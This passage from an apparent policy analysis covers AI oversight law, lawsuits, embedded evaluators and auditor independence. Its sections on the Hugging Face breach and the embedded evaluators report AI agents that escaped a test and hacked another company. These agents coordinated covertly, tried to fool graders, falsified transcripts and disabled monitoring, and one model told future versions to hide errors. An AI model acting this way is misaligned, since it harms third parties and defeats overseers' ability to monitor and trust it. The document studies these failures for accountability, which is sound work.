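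xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Much depends here on what kind of speech it is, because American courts give states more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political speech. Bernal decided that a summary is probably commercial speech, since it gives customers facts they can use to choose between AI models. xAI replied that customers don't care about training data, and that California really wanted to influence what its models say by exposing data it considered biased. The judge found nothing in the law to support this. The remark about bias that xAI quoted came from a trade union federation that had supported the bill. xAI's third claim, under the Due Process Clause, did not persuade him either.

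xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the appeal judges seemed doubtful about its case and mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

Bernal thought the law was probably constitutional because the summaries help customers choose a product, though he did not make a final ruling. That reasoning would fit less well with a safety rule that required developers to publish evidence of dangers to people other than their customers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A state could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring developers to report the evidence confidentially to a regulator.

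### Reporting incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries cover models that outsiders might otherwise know nothing about, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

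A developer also has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

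"Catastrophic" here means more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

According to Goyal and colleagues, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. They point out that the law's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The breach caused no known injuries and began in a cybersecurity evaluation. One could argue that the exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, not to see whether its agents would escape. Even then, the incident would have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

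The narrow definition spares the state many reports about minor failures in testing. But developers are most likely to first discover dangerous behaviour in a test, and an attack on another company's servers does harm even if it starts in one. By contrast, OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach under the AI Act, Euractiv reported.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has happened. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition, which largely follows California's, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might go unreported in New York too.

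### Evidence through a lawsuit

A state can also investigate a developer under older laws that were not written for AI. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November. The office claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

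California's complaint against OpenAI cites more than 80 occasions, all reported by OpenAI itself, on which AI agents escaped the company's control during tests (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. According to the complaint, agents in use inside OpenAI were also able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This comes closer to what SB 53 requires developers to report, because the agents were not being tested.

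If the case goes ahead, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. California could ask for test logs, internal messages about known weaknesses, and perhaps the instructions to graders, if it can show that the rewards encouraged agents to break rules. In the copyright cases, judges made OpenAI hand over millions of chats through discovery. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wrote that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency".

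A lawsuit is a slow way to oversee a technology that changes every few months. It usually starts after something has gone wrong, and it covers only what is relevant to the claims. A judge may keep much of the evidence confidential, and the company can settle before it produces any. Developers may also write less down for fear of having to hand it over in a lawsuit, as they may already do because of copyright.

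California is seeking a small penalty, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people who saw them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order requiring better monitoring and secure test environments, which would matter more to the company than the penalties.

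OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### How the laws compare

| | Who gets the information | Detail | Verification | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | The public | Types of data, datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains | The AI Office checks the form, not the data | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
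| EU documentation and requests | The AI Office | Sources, selection and filtering, plus test results for models with systemic risk | Further questions, then an evaluation of the model | The same, and possible limits on the model in the EU |
| AB 2013 | The public | Brief answers on twelve topics | Only if the attorney general investigates | Probably $2,500 per violation, under the Unfair Competition Law |
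| SB 53 | California's emergency office, and the public for safety frameworks and model reports | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Little routine checking | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York State, and the public for safety frameworks | Similar to SB 53 | A new state office can follow up | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's suit | The attorney general and the court | Whatever relevant evidence the court orders | Testimony under oath and experts on both sides | Penalties, loss of profits and a court order |

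On paper, the AI Office has the broadest powers, because it can ask for information before anything goes wrong and then examine the model. A court is better at testing whether a company is telling the truth, but only in the case before it.

### Who can use a public summary?

One criticism of public summaries is that they help copyright holders more than the people who oversee safety. Judging by Recital 107, the EU intended its version to do this, and its template sorts data mainly by source. A newspaper that finds its website among the top 10% of domains has a reason to ask for a licence or consult a lawyer. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, filed a brief supporting California's law, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*.

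An overseer who wants to know whether a model learned hazardous biology gets much less information. AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether it cleaned its data and why. "We remove harmful content" might be enough, and would be true whether the filter removed 8% of the documents or almost none. A summary also wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents or a faulty reward. None of AB 2013's twelve topics concerns the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning.

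Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, argue that disclosure also protects the public. Their best example is a widely used image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. But the researchers found it because they could look inside the dataset. A summary with the dataset's name and approximate size would not have revealed the material, though once it was found, anyone could have used such summaries to check which other models had trained on the dataset.

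When someone discovers that a source is contaminated or that an attacker has tampered with it, an overseer can also use the summaries to see which developers to ask first, as long as the source is large enough to appear in them. The summaries also put a developer's claims on record. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes, and an employee who knows that a summary omits a dataset can report it there.

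## What do evaluators working inside the companies get to see?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Embedded evaluators can read the original records, while a regulator that asks for documents mostly sees what the developer has written for it. OpenAI let a small team work this way in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and in November it agreed to longer assessments by four organisations. Both times it kept some control over what the evaluators could see and publish.

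### Six days at OpenAI

After a breach that SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report, the company voluntarily invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought.

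The investigation covered seven questions, including how the agents worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their own transcripts. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation left out earlier incidents from training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were mistakenly impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. An agent could leave a message by creating a folder there, and other agents could find it.

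About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

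According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that OpenAI had at first reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. To prevent another attack by agents that only want the solutions, a developer can guard the solutions better. If the agents want to hide their cheating from a grader, the developer also has to fix the impossible tasks and find out why its models react to them like this.

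The three investigators could not have read all of the evidence. At one message a minute, eight hours a day, the messages alone would have taken them about 49 days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

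More time also gave the team a more complete record on which to base its conclusions. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back because the first report raised questions about how the company had put the data together. The team pointed out gaps in its second report, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts on the third visit.

The messages and transcripts in the fuller record show what the agents did and how they reasoned, but they are much weaker evidence of why training had produced models willing to carry out the attack. Before the investigation, METR had called for outsiders to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, so that they could trace a model's motives back to its training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack primarily to a research prototype that the company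 never intended to release.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' published report. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought in their private report. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. They were free to say whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed removals, and they said it hadn't. The public version was still 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while OpenAI's own report was 37.

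The investigators also admitted they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000.

METR and Redwood had less freedom to publish in another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI laptops or other devices stayed in the building. They found several flaws, including one that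 agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promising to have embedded evaluators at the company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

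On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the company's first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment (whether they behave as intended). The post describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to staff. But Anthropic also said it had not yet decided many details, including what information evaluators should get and how they should report what they find.

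Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so it's unclear how much will go to embedded evaluators. The partnership isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers.

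Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own money, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics such as David Sacks have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They said that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. They also called for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures.

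In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. A company could probably claim to comply by hiring almost any outside assessor. By contrast, if a company promises "employee-like access", outsiders can compare that promise with the actual terms of access.

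### Why work inside the company?

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* points out that outside evaluators have usually arrived after post-training, shortly before release. By then they may have missed useful evidence from training. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

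Tests before release also miss models that a company never releases. One such model, the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, did serious harm while OpenAI was still testing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, therefore argues that outsiders need to examine how developers use and control their models internally. Some of its authors had worked on the three access levels proposed in January. The paper recommends starting with how a company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned.

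The paper also argues that embedded work allows stronger security. In the monitoring project, the evaluators read sensitive code on devices that stayed in OpenAI's building, so the company did not have to send them a copy.

GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also wants companies to agree in advance on whom evaluators should tell about a problem too urgent to wait for the next report. A quarterly report would not have helped during the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day. Someone with the authority to stop the agents would have had to hear about it within hours.

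Many researchers, including those at Apollo Research, think outsiders working permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the breach. This is plausible, since two visiting researchers who were looking for flaws in the monitoring system found serious ones in about three weeks. But an evaluator studying something else might have missed the attack, as OpenAI itself did at the time.

Apollo wants the same access as an employee, including data and logs that a developer might prefer to hide. Evaluators could then check a company's claims about test results and find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of testing whether models resist being shut down. A model might do well because the developer had trained it for that test, and evaluators would need to see the training data to find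 out.

### Who controls the report?

Once evaluators began to negotiate with the companies, the two sides disagreed over the right to publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently changed its position in some of its talks.

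Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. Anthropic therefore has the most control early in an arrangement, when the public knows least about it. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say if it had made major redactions.

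Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that a particular reward taught a model to hide its mistakes. The design of that reward might help a competitor, but readers need it to judge whether the evaluator has found the real cause. One person who knew of earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

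The companies also discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would make it harder to carry secrets between rivals, but it would also use up the small supply of experienced evaluators and make companies harder to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and METR could only write it because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given it access to internal models and information.

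Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can decide whom to invite next time, even if it never rejects a report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation.

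Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, according to the posts in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any trade secrets. Wang warned that the remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns.

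OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter to the company had mentioned, and it denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter that models' reasoning needs to stay open to monitoring, and that it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators.

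Outsiders can't tell which version is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. One of their fears did not come true, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month. But the dismissals may still make other employees cautious. If staff don't know what their former colleagues told METR that they shouldn't have, they may say as little as possible to the next evaluator.

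### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to the company's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outside evaluators had hardly ever received training data before.

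Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs of "subversion", which here means that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions
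- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

To check the first claim, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with records of reinforcement learning that include the model's rewards and, where available, its reasoning. It can also query checkpoints from different stages of training. Apollo could use the rewards to trace an unwanted behaviour to its cause, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and use the checkpoints to see when the behaviour became more common.

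But OpenAI will give access only for the agreed claims, and only for particular models and periods. It can also withhold information because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, but Apollo may have trouble telling whether OpenAI has kept that promise, since Apollo won't see what is withheld.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

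The rule for conversations is stricter. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The public would then know that something was missing, but not what the employee had said. The rule stops Apollo from publishing office rumours as findings, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over facts that exist only in people's memories.

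The table compares these terms with those of the two projects in the summer.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Review of the monitoring system | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people for six days | Two people over about three weeks | Six people over four months |
| Material | Messages and transcripts | Internal code and documents | Relevant training data, rewards, checkpoints, code, test results and monitoring records |
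| Contact with staff | Staff answered questions | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Public report | 91 pages | Broad summary | Two reports |
| Can the evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes | Not independently | Yes |

If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the team that investigated the breach. That should give them time to design new tests and follow up on odd results.

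METR plans two assessments. In one, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run and will have access to checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for the other assessment, in which METR will test OpenAI's monitoring again.

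Transluce will study the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after post-training and look for gaps in them. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will do less than the other assessments to help the public check the company's claims.

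Together, the four agreements cover two of the subjects GovAI recommended, monitoring and alignment. None of the assessments seems to be mainly about agents' permissions and security controls, although weak isolation between agents made the message board possible.

### Is this employee-like access?

Several safety researchers say OpenAI gives its evaluators too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that each evaluator has a narrow task and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's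 promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

Mowshowitz is more positive about the agreements themselves, because he thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators and valuable questions when nobody was forcing it to. But he agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI's announcement cites its White House Accord commitments without mentioning the pledge.

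OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

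Some of OpenAI's limits are reasonable. Few employees of a large company can see everything, and the security experts RUSI consulted recommended giving evaluators only what each test requires. Slack also contains personal messages and possibly legal advice. These reasons don't fully explain why the company must be involved before an employee talks to Apollo. An engineer who has noticed a serious problem may not want managers to know who reported it, particularly after the dismissals in October.

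Narrow access also makes it harder to find unexpected problems. An evaluator who could read Slack might see an engineer complain that a grader was rewarding dishonest answers, and examine that grader. Without Slack access, the evaluator has to think of the problem first or hope that someone on the approved list mentions it.

Wider access would not settle every question, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. For example, it might not be enough to verify Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If models attempted subversion in 20 of a million tasks inside OpenAI without setting off the monitor, an evaluator who read 5,000 of the transcripts at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt.

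The transcripts may not be accurate either. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found successful changes of this kind, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. To rely on such records, an evaluator also needs logs that the agents could not have altered.

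## Which public-private arrangements would change the incentives?

OpenAI chose its own embedded evaluators and can decide whether they return. A pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how badly this kind of arrangement can distort an audit, and what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Some proposals for AI copy parts of that reform. Others would give developers something they want, such as government data or an advantage in court, in return for letting outsiders check their models.

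### When the polluter pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires a private firm, which measures the factory's pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old rules.

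| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

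A full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged 24,000 presumably skipped some measurements and filled in plausible numbers.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, when 59% actually did, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Factories then reduced their pollution by 28%, and the largest cuts came from the dirtiest ones, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

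Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

The old rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Gujarat certified its auditors and reviewed them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. These safeguards did not stop the false reports while factories chose and paid their auditors.

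The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an auditor gains *B* from a false report, mostly in future business, and loses *L* if someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*. Lying pays if

*B* > *p* × *L*

If 20% of audits are re-checked, an auditor must stand to lose at least five times what it would gain from lying to be deterred. Randomly assigning auditors makes the gain much smaller, because a factory can't reward its auditor by hiring it again. The factory could still offer a bribe, but re-checks make bribery more expensive because the auditor will want compensation for the risk of being caught.

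### Does the comparison fit AI?

AI evaluators face similar pressure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days was too short for a full evaluation, just as 24,000 rupees is too little for a full audit, although SecureBio disclosed the problem and reduced the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

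AI evaluators can have conflicts of interest that don't come from fees. METR doesn't charge developers, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power encourages it to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. A central pool would have to pay for computing power as well as staff, so that evaluators don't depend on developers for it.

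In Gujarat, the engineers could repeat a measurement with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, and expect a similar result. AI evaluation is different because two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. Rerunning the first evaluator's tests and reading the same logs would still expose invented results, but not a badly chosen test.

Re-checking a fixed share of audits is also less likely to reach a false report when there are few audits. If a Gujarat auditor falsified 10 reports, re-checking 20% of audits would reach at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For an AI evaluator that falsified two reports a year, the probability would be only 36%. Because there are so few frontier models, an overseer should probably re-check most of their audits.

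Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the factories. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator took part in the study from the start. A more honest audit may change much less if the government can't or won't act on it.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

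The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to Gujarat's reform. It asks Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for AI auditors and accredit those that meet them. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could then not choose a lenient auditor or drop one that found a problem.

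The Federation prefers this to having an agency do all the testing because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same problem. The White House forced out a director of CAISI after four days, so it might also pressure whoever assigns the auditors. A public lottery among accredited firms would be less open to such pressure than case-by-case decisions.

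A non-profit could hold the money instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund that an independent organisation would run with advice from industry and civil society. The companies paying for it might still try to influence who qualifies as an assessor, but fixing the fees several years ahead would at least stop them from cutting the budget after an unfavourable assessment.

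Random assignment would also send auditors from one developer to its rivals, which OpenAI and Anthropic fear. According to NPR, the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, so a clearinghouse could hardly bar whole firms from working for two rivals. It might do better to bar individual staff members from doing so and keep the notes from each audit on the developer's premises.

The biggest weakness is that developers can stay out, whereas Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit or risk closure.

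### Saying how thorough an audit was

A customer who hears that a model "passed an audit" doesn't know whether the auditor spent four days sending prompts or four months reading training records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to make this clear. These levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, while Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels describe what an evaluator can see.

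Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on what the company says and examines the company as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. An audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model.

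Customers could write the levels into their terms. A government could require AAL-2 for a model it uses in hospitals, and an insurer could charge more to cover a model at AAL-1. A developer that refused an audit would then lose sales. But this depends on what the customer wants, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions on the model.

Someone also has to check that auditors deserve the levels they claim. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to oversee the firms that audit American listed companies. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require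 it. American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that independent verification needs records made at the time, because otherwise oversight begins too late. Even an auditor chosen at random can't check how a developer set a reward if nobody wrote it down.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", an idea she developed partly with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would decide how safe AI has to be and license private regulators, which would compete to find good ways of meeting that standard. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them.

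Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for a similar system, calls the private bodies "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes participation as voluntary for developers. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists what they might gain, including a competitive advantage, protection in lawsuits and insurance cover.

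The main argument for competition is that private firms can improve their tests faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. Fathom expects a "race to the top". But Gujarat's auditors also competed, by charging less than proper measurements cost and by gaining a reputation for leniency. Competition improves quality only if the people choosing the auditor want accurate audits.

The government could revoke the licences of bad verifiers, but identifying them may take a long time. Suppose a model approved by a careful verifier has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and one approved by a careless verifier has a 5% chance. If each verifier approves one model, the chance of a clean record after five years is 95% for the careful verifier and 77% for the careless one. A government that waits for disasters will learn very little, and too late, so it would need re-checks like those in Gujarat.

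AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has reason to want an honest assessment. This would probably work better for common accidents than for catastrophes, because an insurer can't pay for losses far larger than its capital.

### What California signed

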